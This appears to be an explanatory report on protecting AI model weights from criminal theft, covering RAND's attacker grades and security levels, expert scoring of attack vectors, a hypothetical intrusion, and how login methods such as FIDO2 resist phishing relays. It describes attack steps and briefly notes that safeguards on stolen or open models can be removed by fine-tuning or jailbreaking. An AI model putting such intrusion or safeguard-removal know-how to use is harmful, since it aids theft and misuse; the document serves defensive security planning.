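# Baseline Protection of AI Model Weights Against Criminals and Opportunistic Attackers

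## What is being protected, from whom, and with which controls

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Companies that sell access to their models therefore keep the weights secret. Much of this work is ordinary company security: secure logins, prompt software updates, narrow permissions, records of who opened what, and outside audits of these controls. These measures stop many intruders, but it is much less certain that they would stop an organised criminal group that wants one particular model.

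Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. The report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, sorts attackers into five grades and matches each grade with a level of defence. The lowest three grades range from hobbyists to crime syndicates, and the upper two mainly cover states.

### The weights and their copies

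RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. The weights also embody the training data and any improvements the engineers found. A thief who copies the weights gets all of this without paying for it. RAND counted only two other things the thief needs, computing power to run the model and the model's architecture. It put the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, is a much smaller secret than the weights, more employees have to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen weight file works at once, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to somebody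 who can train a model.

The files are big. RAND assumed terabytes for a frontier model (one that matches or beats the best of its day), and that size makes copying easier to notice or block than the theft of a document. But a company can't simply lock one copy in a vault, because too many systems need to read it. RAND listed five environments in which a developer has to protect a model:

- training, where the weights come into being
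- research, where staff experiment on the finished model, for instance by training it a little further (fine-tuning)
- internal use by the company's own employees
- the public service, where customers send requests through a programming interface (an API) and get answers back, but never the files
- on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model independently.

A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can target the least protected one, so RAND included "additional (less secure) copies" of sensitive data among the ways to get around a company's main defences.

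Stealing a file also differs from stealing an object because the original stays where it was. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, pointed out in its coverage of RAND's work that an intruder could steal and misuse weights without anyone knowing. Once the developer finds out, it can cancel a stolen password or suspend a customer's account, but it cannot delete a file on somebody else's disk.

A stolen model is most like an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files on purpose. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing such models, notes that nobody can recall them after release and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning or by jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model ignores its rules). Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with open weights the safeguards are "effectively meaningless" (*Open-weight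 AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). The same is true of a stolen copy. RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND calls its attacker grades "operational capacity", or OC. Each has a ceiling on what a single operation can draw on.

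- OC1, amateur attempts, reaches up to one person with some limited professional skill who spends several days and $1,000, with no infrastructure or access to start from.
- OC2, professional opportunistic efforts, reaches up to one broadly capable security professional who spends several weeks and $10,000 and already has some attack infrastructure, but no access to the target.
- OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders, reaches up to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and $1 million with major infrastructure behind them, and it also takes in employees who have far fewer resources but hold real access.

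Each security level (SL) corresponds to a class of attacker. Systems at SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts, those at SL2 can likely stop most professional attacks that are untargeted or of moderate effort, and those at SL3 can likely stop crime syndicates and insiders.

The grades rank operations rather than gangs. RAND put many world-renowned criminal groups in OC3, but it put capable hacker groups in OC2 whenever their attack is untargeted or low on their list of priorities. The same gang can therefore be an SL2 problem when it tries one trick on ten thousand companies, and an SL3 problem when it picks one of them and persists. An OC3 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC2 operation, and it lasts months instead of weeks. Even three people with $50,000 exceed the OC2 ceiling, and SL2 offers no assurance against them.

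SL2 also leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An outside criminal who takes over an employee's account can do roughly what the employee can, and RAND expected measures against insiders to reduce this risk too. Those measures mostly begin at SL3.

It is hard to tell from outside how many AI companies are at this point. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and added that none of this is public. The RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, though the plan may have changed since. If either account is roughly right, the limits of SL2 have mattered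 in practice for some of the most capable models.

### What criminals could gain

Extortion is probably the most familiar way to make money from stolen weights. A group could copy the weights and threaten to publish them unless the developer pays, and the threat would have force because publication is irreversible. But a gang that only wants a ransom might do as well with customer records or internal email, which are smaller and are stored in more places. Extortion over weights is only a plausible extension of what criminals do with other stolen data.

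Selling the weights also requires the files, plus a buyer with the hardware to run them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a thief who can't use a stolen research idea might sell it to somebody better equipped. A weight file should be easier to sell, since it works as it is. But criminals already sell something cheaper, access to models through stolen logins, which leaves the weights with the developer. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times story, Google's threat researchers found underground markets offering access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account.

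Stolen weights are most valuable to criminals for unrestricted use. A criminal using a stolen account is still subject to the developer's safeguards, and the developer can monitor for abuse and ban the account. A criminal who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, train the safeguards away, and use it without anyone seeing their prompts. But anyone can download an open-weight model for free and remove its safeguards the same way, so theft gains a criminal only the difference in ability between the stolen model and the best free one. That difference isn't always large. CBS News reported that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, ranks its strongest open-weight model behind the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of some closed models on certain tasks.

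Criminals who want free computing don't need to steal model weights. With an exposed server or a stolen API key, they can use AI models or computing power at the owner's expense, a form of theft called LLMjacking (Help Net Security, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, 2026). Stealing a frontier model would add to their costs, because they would need machines to run it.

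SecurityWeek adds a narrower motive for theft, which is that a fraudster could study a bank's stolen fraud-detection model to learn which fraud it misses. This attack requires the model's weights, but the model need not come from a frontier developer.

Many criminals can get what they want from an account or an API key, which probably reduces the number of groups that would try to steal model weights. This offers little reassurance about a group that has decided to steal them, since such a group is by definition no longer opportunistic.

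### The baseline controls

Most of the measures RAND lists for SL1 and SL2 would be familiar to the IT department of any big company. Several concern the login. An identity provider is a central service that checks who a user is and confirms that identity to other systems. Single sign-on (SSO) uses it to let an employee log in once and then open email, documents, code and cloud storage. The company can set rules and shut accounts in one place, but an intruder who gets through that one login can also reach many systems. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code, an approval on a phone or a small hardware key. After the login, the system issues a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in. A thief who copies the token may not need the password or the second proof.

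Patching means installing the updates that software makers release to fix security holes. It matters most right after a release, when the hole is public and many machines still have it.

Least privilege limits what an account can do once somebody is inside the system. *Least privilege*, a glossary entry from NIST, the American standards agency, defines it as restricting users, and the programs that act for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. Neither an engineer who works on the billing page nor the billing program needs to read the weights.

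Encryption makes a file unreadable without a key, so the key itself must be protected. At SL2, RAND wants all keys in a key management system, a service that decides who may use each key and records every use. Encryption protects well against someone who steals a disk, but less well against someone who controls an account authorized to decrypt the file. The model normally can't run unless some program has that authorization.

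Access logs record who opened which file, when and from where. They can help stop a theft only if a person or an alarm flags an unusual entry in time, but they also help investigators afterwards.

Outside audits check whether the other controls exist and work. The two best-known kinds are SOC 2 and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 audit, an accountant reports on a service company's stated controls, and the stricter Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and an organisation can have its management system certified against it.

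### An intrusion in five steps

Suppose a criminal group wants to steal a mid-sized AI company's model weights and starts by targeting one of the company's engineers.

1. *A stolen password.* The engineer's laptop runs an old version of its web browser. A web page uses a known hole in it to install an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, session tokens and keys. Patching should stop this, because the update that closes the hole has been out for weeks.
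2. *The login.* The group types the password into the company's identity provider. MFA should stop them here, since they have no second proof.
3. *Wider permissions.* Suppose they get in anyway. The engineer's account can't read the weights, but it can read a folder of old scripts, and one script contains the key of a backup program with access to nearly all of the company's storage. Least privilege should stop this step twice over: the engineer had no need of the folder, and the backup program had no need of the weights.
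4. *Finding the weights.* With the program's key the group lists one storage area after another and looks for very large files. It finds a copy that a research team made for an experiment and forgot. The access logs should give the group away, because a backup program that normally runs at night is now browsing research folders in the afternoon. Someone has to notice and cut it off.
5. *Copying them out.* The group starts to download the files. Encryption should make the haul worthless, provided that the key management system refuses the backup program the key. The logs offer another chance too, since terabytes take time to move.

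An outside audit takes place months before any of these steps. The auditor might ask why laptops run old browsers or who reviews the backup program's permissions.

On paper the group has to beat five controls in a row. An opportunist who fails at the second step will usually try another company, which is good enough for the defender. A group that has chosen this company will instead try another employee, or look for a session token that lets it skip the second proof of identity. RAND's feasibility scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND notes that where many attempts are likely, the chance that one of them succeeds is higher. As an invented example, if a login defence has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Later steps can still fail, and real attempts are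 not independent, since a company that spots the first may strengthen its defences against the rest. But a persistent group can test each control repeatedly, so controls designed for opportunists may not hold against a professional group that has chosen its target.

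## What security experts judge the baseline can stop

The estimate that an SL2 company can hold off opportunists but not crime syndicates rests on expert judgement. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report that defines the levels, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) interviewed specialists about how attackers might reach a model's weights and how likely each attack is to succeed. They also worked with the specialists to decide which controls belong at each level. They did not measure how often thieves succeed against companies at each level.

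### How RAND collected the judgements

RAND lists 32 interviewees in its methods chapter and 31 in its conclusion. The 32 were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. More than half worked or had worked for a frontier developer. In informal interviews, the researchers asked which attacks AI companies overlook and which measures the companies should adopt first. They varied the wording and sometimes skipped questions outside a person's field. They warn that some of the report's recommendations may not have had every expert's support.

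RAND used these conversations and published sources to list 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights. These range from guessing a password to a military takeover of the building. RAND included an attack if it found a case of someone using it successfully on a real system. It also included some attacks without a public case, either because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely, or because several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

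The experts then scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. Each score covers a 20-point range of the chance of success, from up to 20% for a 1 to more than 80% for a 5. The chance is for one operation against one target, both picked arbitrarily. RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the intruder towards the weights. Taking over a company laptop counts if it leads towards the weights, even if several steps remain, but not if the laptop has no useful permissions. The scores are therefore not probabilities of theft, and RAND did not combine them to estimate one.

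RAND told the experts to assume that the target was an average technology company with the protections that everybody can get, which it equates with SL1. If an attack was aimed at one particular defence, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. The scores are therefore estimates of how well opportunists and syndicates would do against SL1. The report has no matching scores for a company at SL2, so it gives no figure for how much the extra controls reduce a syndicate's chances.

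Nevo and colleagues used the scores to assign controls against each attack to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that attack. Phishing an employee scores 3 even for amateurs, so defences against it start at SL1. Bribery scores 1 for amateurs and professional opportunists but 4 for crime syndicates and insiders (OC3), so defences against it start at SL3. In their table, 10 attacks score above 1 for amateurs, 15 for professional opportunists, and 29 for crime syndicates and insiders. By this rule, a company that moves from SL2 to SL3 has to deal with nearly twice as many kinds of attack.

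The rule allows some risk, because an attack that works one time in six still scores 1 and so adds no controls to the level. The researchers applied the rule flexibly, adding controls that experts wanted for other reasons, such as having a second defence in case one fails. They say they had no strict formula for this and compromised between conflicting advice.

### Where syndicates pull ahead

These are the scores that Nevo and colleagues report for the attacks most relevant to ordinary company security.

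| Attack | OC2, professional opportunists | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff, including phishing) | 4 (60–80%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Using exposed passwords or keys | 3 (40–60%) | 4 (60–80%) |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 (20–40%) | 3 (40–60%) |
| Widening access after entry | 3 (40–60%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Known flaw, update available but not installed | 4 (60–80%) | 4 (60–80%) |
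| Finding and using a flaw nobody has reported | 2 (20–40%) | 4 (60–80%) |
| Misconfiguration | 2 (20–40%) | 3 (40–60%) |
| Extra, less secure copies of the data | 2 (20–40%) | 3 (40–60%) |
| Suppliers' services and equipment | 2 (20–40%) | 4 (60–80%) |
| Outside code built into the company's own | 2 (20–40%) | 4 (60–80%) |
| Suppliers who hold the company's information | 1 (up to 20%) | 2 (20–40%) |
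| Bribery and voluntary cooperation | 1 (up to 20%) | 4 (60–80%) |
| Extortion of staff | 1 (up to 20%) | 4 (60–80%) |

Opportunists already score well on tricking staff and on exploiting software the company hasn't updated. They score the same as the stronger attackers on missing updates, presumably because a known flaw is about as useful to one competent hacker as to ten. A company at SL1 that fixes these two weaknesses removes the opportunists' best options and some of the stronger attackers' good ones.

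Syndicates gain most on bribery and extortion, where the score rises from 1 to 4. Nevo and colleagues use "bribery" broadly, to include employees with a grudge or a cause and people who don't know they are being bribed, such as an engineer who accepts money to try out a new product. The briber can pose as anyone and invent a purpose the employee is likely to approve of, which makes a refusal less likely and a report to the police less dangerous for the briber. The baseline's login and patching controls are not aimed at bribery.

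Suppliers are the other large gap. A company that checks every login may still install a software package that a stranger has tampered with. In one of the report's examples, from 2018, somebody added code that stole Bitcoin to a component of a widely used free package. Nobody discovered it for nearly two months, and by then the affected version had been downloaded 8 million times.

The right-hand column probably overstates what criminal gangs can do, however. OC3 also includes insiders, terrorists and industrial spies, and RAND scored each attack by the category member best at it. The 5 for widening access may fit a senior researcher with a valid account better than a gang that has just broken in from outside. An average gang would score lower on some rows, but RAND doesn't estimate by how much.

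### SL1 and SL2 compared

RAND considers SL1 insufficient against "all but the most trivial attackers". SL2 keeps all of SL1's controls and tightens many of them. Nevo and colleagues list the controls for each level, and the lists differ as follows.

| Control | SL1 | SL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | Within 14 days on corporate devices, or a month if the update is difficult or risky | Within 7 days on personal devices and 21 days on production systems; no access until installed |
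| Encryption of the weights | At least 128-bit, "best effort" | At least 256-bit in storage, with all keys in a key management system |
| Second proof at login | Usually a text message or an authentication app | FIDO hardware keys for sensitive interactions |
| Access logs | Which account opened the weights, and when | Every sensitive interaction, in a log that nobody can edit |
| Testing | Internal review at least once a year | Review and penetration test (a commissioned break-in attempt) by an accredited outside firm |
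| Copies of the weights | Mainly in a commercial cloud; staff trusted to keep sensitive data internal | Only on servers, never on laptops; the company blocks stray copies or searches for them regularly |
| Suppliers | Check the reputation of important software | Security team reviews every new supplier |
| Responding to an intrusion | A security team, possibly of one person | A qualified team on call day and night |
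| Staff | Security training for new employees | Regular training for everyone, plus simulated phishing |

Doubling the length of the encryption key probably adds the least protection against criminals, because no gang can come close to breaking even 128-bit encryption by trying every key already. Moving the keys into a key management system helps more, since it stops engineers from leaving them in readable files.

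Changing the login method is a bigger step. A FIDO key is a device whose response works only on the genuine site, so a fake login page can't pass it on. SL2 also requires employees to use the key again for every sensitive interaction, or at least whenever a short period (Nevo and colleagues suggest 60 seconds) has passed since they last used it. A thief who has copied a session token would have very little time to use it. Nevo and colleagues define sensitive interactions as direct access to the weights, code that can reach them, and code or settings that affect the system's security. The rule doesn't cover email and chat unless the company extends it to them, and an intruder who reads an engineer's email can learn a good deal about where to go next.

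Logs that nobody can edit make it harder for intruders to cover their tracks, but SL2 only requires the company to record sensitive interactions and be able to review them. Continuous review by staff and automatic alarms for unusual behaviour aren't required until SL3. In the imagined intrusion of the previous section, a backup program browsed research folders in the afternoon. An SL2 company would have a reliable record of this, but SL2 doesn't require anyone to look at it that day.

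For SL2 as a whole, Nevo and colleagues stress completeness over sophistication. Their main worry is a blind spot, such as one email system that doesn't require a second proof of identity or one forgotten server. They also warn that strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another, since a thief can usually take a different route. A company with nine-tenths of the controls may therefore still be open to the opportunistic attackers SL2 is meant to stop.

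### The step to SL3

SL3 is the first level meant to defend against persistent attackers. Nevo and colleagues tell defenders to assume that the intruder has an unexpected advantage, such as an employee's access, an unreported software flaw, or better knowledge of the system than its developers have. Most of the controls added at this level limit what an intruder can do with such an advantage.

- **Few stores.** The weights sit in a small number of centrally managed places, on machines that do nothing less secure. Researchers can't make another copy on their own. (The report calls centralising copies critical at SL2 already, but the full requirement comes at SL3.)
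- **Interfaces that resist copying.** Even authorised staff no longer read the files directly. They may use functions that the security team has checked, run their own code in an environment that lets out very little data (the example is under 1% of the model's size per year), or work in a room with no outside connection.
- **Fewer people.** At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 may work in the isolated room, and 20 may make copies.
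- **Approval by several people.** At least two must approve a change to sensitive code. A full copy of the weights needs several approvals, one of them from a top executive such as the head of security.
- **An insider programme.** The company checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems every six months. It also teaches staff to report odd behaviour. The report cites an American defence study of employees convicted of taking data out, in which people had noticed something worrying before the arrest in almost 40% of cases.
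- **Two independent layers of security.** Each must hold even if the other has failed completely. Testers attack them separately, and a break in either counts as a failure of the whole.
- **NIST SP 800-171.** This is the American standard for contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified government information. SL3 includes the measures it describes or their equivalent.

The supplier rule also changes at SL3. Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be about as secure as the company itself, and no outside service may access the weights.

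Several of these controls would have stopped the imagined intrusion however the thieves got in. The backup program could not have read the weights, and the forgotten research copy would not have existed. An employee who takes a bribe has less to sell, because most employees can't reach the files and those who can are not able to copy them alone. At SL2, by contrast, much depends on keeping the intruder out of any account that can reach the weights.

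The baseline makes work less convenient and requires security staff. Nevo and colleagues note that popular tools for debugging a model or studying its internals need full access to the weights, so they don't meet the requirements of any permitted interface. They also set a minimum for the security team of two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. This requirement is hardest on small AI companies. It takes up about a quarter of the staff at a company of 100 people, but only 5% at companies with 480 or more.

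RAND's later work on training methods suggests that the step is still achievable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the two lowest levels for protecting such methods "security hygiene" that most organisations with sensitive AI techniques could adopt quickly. They judge that the third level adds real protection against insiders and organised crime, and that a company could likely achieve it while still looking like an ordinary company. Their levels cover secrets held in people's heads and documents, so the judgement applies only roughly to weights. But weights should be easier to protect, since a company can gather them on a few servers.

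### How far to trust the agreement

RAND found that experts' opinions on what is feasible were closer together for the three weaker grades of attacker than for states. Nevo and colleagues add that the experts largely agreed on the control lists for SL1 and SL2. On SL3 they disagreed over details, with some wanting a slightly stricter list and others a slightly looser one. The sharpest dispute over access was about how many people should have it. Some experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the company cut that number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Some experts also found it very useful to limit how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights, while others found such limits both ineffective and harmful to normal work.

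This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. According to RAND, most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and after the first round they saw the draft scores before giving their views. The researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This catches errors efficiently, but a score might stand because nobody in the relevant field examined it closely. People also tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. The published scores aren't true averages, because some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers and the researchers had to estimate the centre of opinion themselves.

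Shared training could also explain the agreement. Many of the interviewees had learned from the same NIST framework for managing security risk, as Nevo and colleagues acknowledge, so they may have recommended the same controls because those are standard in the profession. The experts also agreed more on which controls belong at a level than on which of those controls contribute most to security, so their agreement is little help to a company that can afford only half the list.

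The report's example rules for strong passwords at SL2 include changing them every several months. It cites NIST's guidelines on digital identity, which advise against this. Since 2017 NIST has advised organisations to force a change when there is evidence that a password has been stolen, not on a fixed schedule, and its 2025 revision prohibits scheduled changes. People who must keep changing their passwords tend to choose weaker ones or add a digit to the old one. The mistake does little harm in a company that also uses hardware keys, but it shows that a customary rule can remain in a list after several expert reviews, even when the cited source contradicts it.

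Nevo and colleagues write that even minor criminals can find out where an employee lives and threaten them with a knife, yet extortion gets the lowest score for both amateurs and opportunists. The score also reflects whether an attacker would be willing to take the risk, which can explain the low number. But this means that leaving extortion out of SL2's concerns depends on a guess about criminals' willingness to take that risk, which is harder to estimate than their technical skill.

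The experts' judgments deserve some trust because they concern real attacks. The report lists hundreds of cases, and the researchers overruled anyone who called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. Some interviewees work defending AI companies and know of incidents that never became public. Ordinary criminal attacks are also common enough for a practitioner to have seen many of them, unlike the top-priority operations of intelligence services. With this experience, experts can plausibly judge that phishing works more often than breaking the encryption, or that syndicates use suppliers better than lone hackers do. Their experience is much less reliable for telling a 50% chance of success from a 70% one. The list of cases can't supply the success rate either, because it leaves out failed attacks.

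The scores also date from 2024, and Nevo and colleagues marked seven of the 38 attacks as likely to change very quickly. Those seven include social engineering and password cracking, two of the main attacks the baseline is meant to stop.

### Legal requirements

RAND did not write the levels as a standard, and the two best-known laws on frontier models don't adopt them.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the models and their physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity, but it doesn't define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary, and companies can use the code to show that they comply with the act. Signatories must name the attackers their security is designed to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders.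 They must then take measures that fit this goal. The code lists some, such as keeping a register of every place that holds the weights and reviewing the software that can reach them, but allows equivalents.

Including insiders goes beyond SL2. The required attackers look much like OC3, but the code doesn't specify how skilled or well funded the outsiders are, so two signatories could name the same attackers and build quite different defences.

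California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is looser. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Covering insiders again goes beyond SL2, but the law doesn't prescribe particular controls or specify a grade of attacker. A developer could probably comply by publishing and carrying out an SL2 programme with some added measures against insiders.

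## How login methods work and which attacks each one stops

Moving from text-message and app codes at SL1 to FIDO hardware keys at SL2 protects against convincing fake login pages. These pages can defeat the codes but not the keys, because the two methods send different information to the server.

The most detailed public rules on logins are in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*. American government agencies have to follow the current version (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), and private companies often use it too. Its chapter on login methods, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, requires that a phishing-resistant method give a fake site nothing usable, even when the user is fooled.

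### Passwords, codes and approvals

When a user types a password, the server checks it against a stored record. On a well-designed server, that record is a hash, the output of a one-way function, so a thief who steals the file still has to guess each password and run the function to check each guess. NIST requires at least 15 characters for a password used alone and 8 for one used with a second form of proof, and it allows at most 100 failed attempts in a row. These rules make guessing hard, but they don't help when an infostealer copies the password or the user types it into a fake site, because the same password works every time.

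To log in with a text-message code, the user enters a random number of at least six digits that the server sends to their phone. The code works only once and expires after at most ten minutes. A thief who has only the password cannot log in. But a criminal may be able to trick or bribe the phone company into moving the user's number to another SIM card (a SIM swap), and so receive the code. Attackers can also intercept messages through SS7, the signalling system that phone networks use to route calls and texts. Codes sent over the phone network are the only login method that NIST classes as "restricted". An organisation that uses them must explicitly accept the risk, offer users an alternative and have a plan in case NIST stops allowing them.

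An authenticator app avoids the phone network. During setup the server gives the app a secret key, K, and keeps a copy. At login, both of them compute

code = last six digits of H(K, ⌊t / 30⌋)

where t is the time in seconds, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and H is a function whose output nobody can predict without K. Thirty seconds is the usual interval, and NIST allows up to two minutes. The server compares its own result with what the user typed. There are a million possible codes, so somebody who guesses 100 times has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. The weakness on the server's side is that it has to keep K for every user, and a thief who copies that list can generate everybody's codes.

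Push approval replaces the code with a question on the phone, such as "Are you trying to sign in?", and the user taps yes or no. A criminal who has the password can trigger this question repeatedly, an attack known as push bombing. Some users approve by accident and others do it to stop the notifications, according to *Implementing Number Matching* by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

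Number matching fixes this problem. The login page shows a number that the user has to type into the app, so someone who gets an unexpected prompt has no number to type. NIST now requires push apps to work roughly like this. It no longer accepts apps that display the number for comparison and then ask for a tap, because users may tap without comparing. It also rejects apps that let the user pick from a short list, because a random tap on a list of three numbers would let the intruder in one time in three. CISA (2022) recommended number matching only as an interim measure, for organisations that can't yet adopt a phishing-resistant method.

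### FIDO2 keys and passkeys

FIDO2 is a set of open standards for logging in with a cryptographic key instead of a typed secret. This kind of login credential is usually called a passkey, and the key can be stored on a small USB device, a phone or a laptop. WebAuthn is the part of FIDO2 that browsers and websites implement. Its third version is *Web Authentication* (2026), from W3C, the main standards body for the web.

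The method uses a key pair. The private key makes signatures, and the matching public key can check a signature but can't make one. In the steps below, the authenticator is whichever device holds the private key.

Registration happens once for each site:

1. The server sends the browser a random number, called a challenge, and the site's identifier, which is a domain name such as lab.example.
2. The browser checks that the page may use this identifier. It has to be the page's own domain or a parent of it.
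3. The user touches the authenticator and often also enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint. The authenticator creates a new key pair for this site alone.
4. The authenticator keeps the private key and returns the public key, which the server stores with the user's account.

Each later login goes like this:

1. The server sends a fresh challenge. W3C's sample code uses 32 random bytes, far too many to guess.
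2. The browser writes a short record, C, which contains the challenge and the page's origin (the address from which the browser loaded it). The page can't change the origin.
3. The browser gives the authenticator the site's identifier and a hash of C. The authenticator looks for a private key that it created for that identifier.
4. After the user's touch, the authenticator computes: signature = Sign(private key, A ‖ SHA-256(C)). Here SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. A is the authenticator's own data, which includes a hash of the site's identifier and flags for whether the user touched it and entered a PIN.
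5. The server checks the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that C contains its own origin and the challenge it has just sent, and that A contains the right identifier and flags. If everything matches, it issues a session token.

The challenge is new each time, so a thief can't record one login and replay it later. A thief who breaks into the server gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

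The server needs to check the origin as well as the identifier because one identifier can cover several addresses. In W3C's example, a page at login.example.com may use either login.example.com or example.com as its identifier. If a criminal took over a forgotten page elsewhere under example.com, the browser would let that page use example.com too, and the server could tell only from the origin that the request came from the wrong place.

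### A fake site in the middle

Suppose an engineer uses an authenticator app to log in to the company's site at login.lab.example. A criminal group registers login-lab.example, with a hyphen instead of the first dot, and puts a copy of the login page there. The group's server relays everything between the engineer and the real site.

1. The engineer follows a link in a message about payroll and types the password into the fake page. The group's server immediately enters it on the genuine page.
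2. The genuine page asks for a code, so the fake page asks for one too.
3. The engineer reads six digits from the app and types them in. The group's server forwards them within a second or two.
4. The genuine server computes the code from its copy of K. The digits match and nobody has used them yet, so it issues a session token to the computer that sent them, which belongs to the group.
5. The fake page shows an error and sends the engineer to the genuine site, where the next attempt works normally.

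The six digits depend on K and the time, but not on the page where the engineer typed them, so the genuine server cannot detect that somebody else relayed them. NIST never counts a typed code as phishing-resistant for this reason. Text-message codes fail in the same way. Number matching does too, because the fake page can display the number from the genuine page and the engineer will type it into the app.

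Now suppose the engineer uses a FIDO key. The group's server gets a challenge from the genuine site and passes it to the engineer's browser. If the fake page requests a signature under the identifier lab.example, the browser blocks the request because it loaded the page from login-lab.example, which isn't part of lab.example. If the page uses its own name, login-lab.example, instead, the authenticator has no private key for it.

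If the group persuaded the engineer to register the key on the fake site, the authenticator would create a new key pair, whose signatures wouldn't match any public key on the genuine account. The signed record would also contain the fake origin. Rewriting the origin before forwarding the record would change the hash of C and invalidate the signature. So the group has the engineer's password but can't log in with it, even though the engineer never noticed anything wrong.

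This protection depends on the site's name. If an attacker could redirect traffic for the genuine domain and also obtain a false certificate for it, the attacker's site would look genuine to the browser. NIST therefore considers channel binding more secure. It ties the signature to one encrypted connection, so the signature is useless on any other. American government smart cards work this way. However, a criminal group would probably find it much easier to steal a session token than to obtain a false certificate.

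The table shows what happens when a thief who already has the password tries each attack. It largely follows CISA's comparison of login methods, which SecurityWeek summarised.

| Login method | Password only | SIM swap | Repeated prompts | Live relay through a fake site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password alone | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in |
| Text-message code | Fails | Gets in | Fails | Gets in |
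| App code | Fails | Fails | Fails | Gets in |
| Push approval | Usually fails | Usually fails | May get in | Gets in |
| Push with number matching | Fails | Fails | Fails | Gets in |
| FIDO key or passkey | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only FIDO and certificates like those on those smart cards meet CISA's definition of phishing-resistant login. According to Route Fifty's *Why you need phishing-resistant MFA* (2022), CISA warned that certificates require "highly mature identity management practices", so FIDO is the more realistic choice for most companies. CISA also expected that some systems would not support these methods and that some staff would resist the change. It advised organisations to start with email, remote access and identity servers, and with people such as system administrators and executives. At an AI company, the people to start with would include anyone who can reach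 the weights.

### Synced passkeys, device-bound keys and NIST's levels

A device-bound private key stays inside one piece of hardware. With a synced passkey, a cloud service copies the private key to the user's other devices, so a user who loses a phone can still log in. Both kinds stop the relay attack because the browser applies the same check on the site's name. NIST added rules for synced passkeys in a supplement, NIST (2024), which the 2025 guidelines replaced.

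Synced passkeys give a thief more ways to get the private key. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* covers three: a break-in at the cloud service, the service's account recovery process, and features that let users share keys. If an engineer syncs a work passkey to a personal cloud account, the security of the company's login partly depends on how well that account is protected against someone falsely claiming to have lost their phone, which the company can't control. NIST's remedies include encrypting the stored keys with a secret that only the user knows, and using device management to keep work keys off unapproved devices and accounts.

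A flag in A shows the server whether the authenticator can sync the key or the key is bound to one device. Some authenticators also provide an attestation, a statement identifying the authenticator's model, signed with a manufacturer's key. A company can use the flag and the attestation to accept only the device-bound keys it has issued.

NIST sorts logins into three authentication assurance levels, or AALs, which are separate from RAND's security levels. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* gives the requirements. Most of the time limits below are recommendations, but the 12-hour limit at AAL3 is mandatory.

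| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs needed | One | Two | Two, including a private key that can't leave its hardware |
| Phishing resistance | Optional | The service must offer it | Required |
| Synced passkeys | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| New login after | 30 days | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| New login after inactivity of | No limit | 1 hour | 15 minutes |

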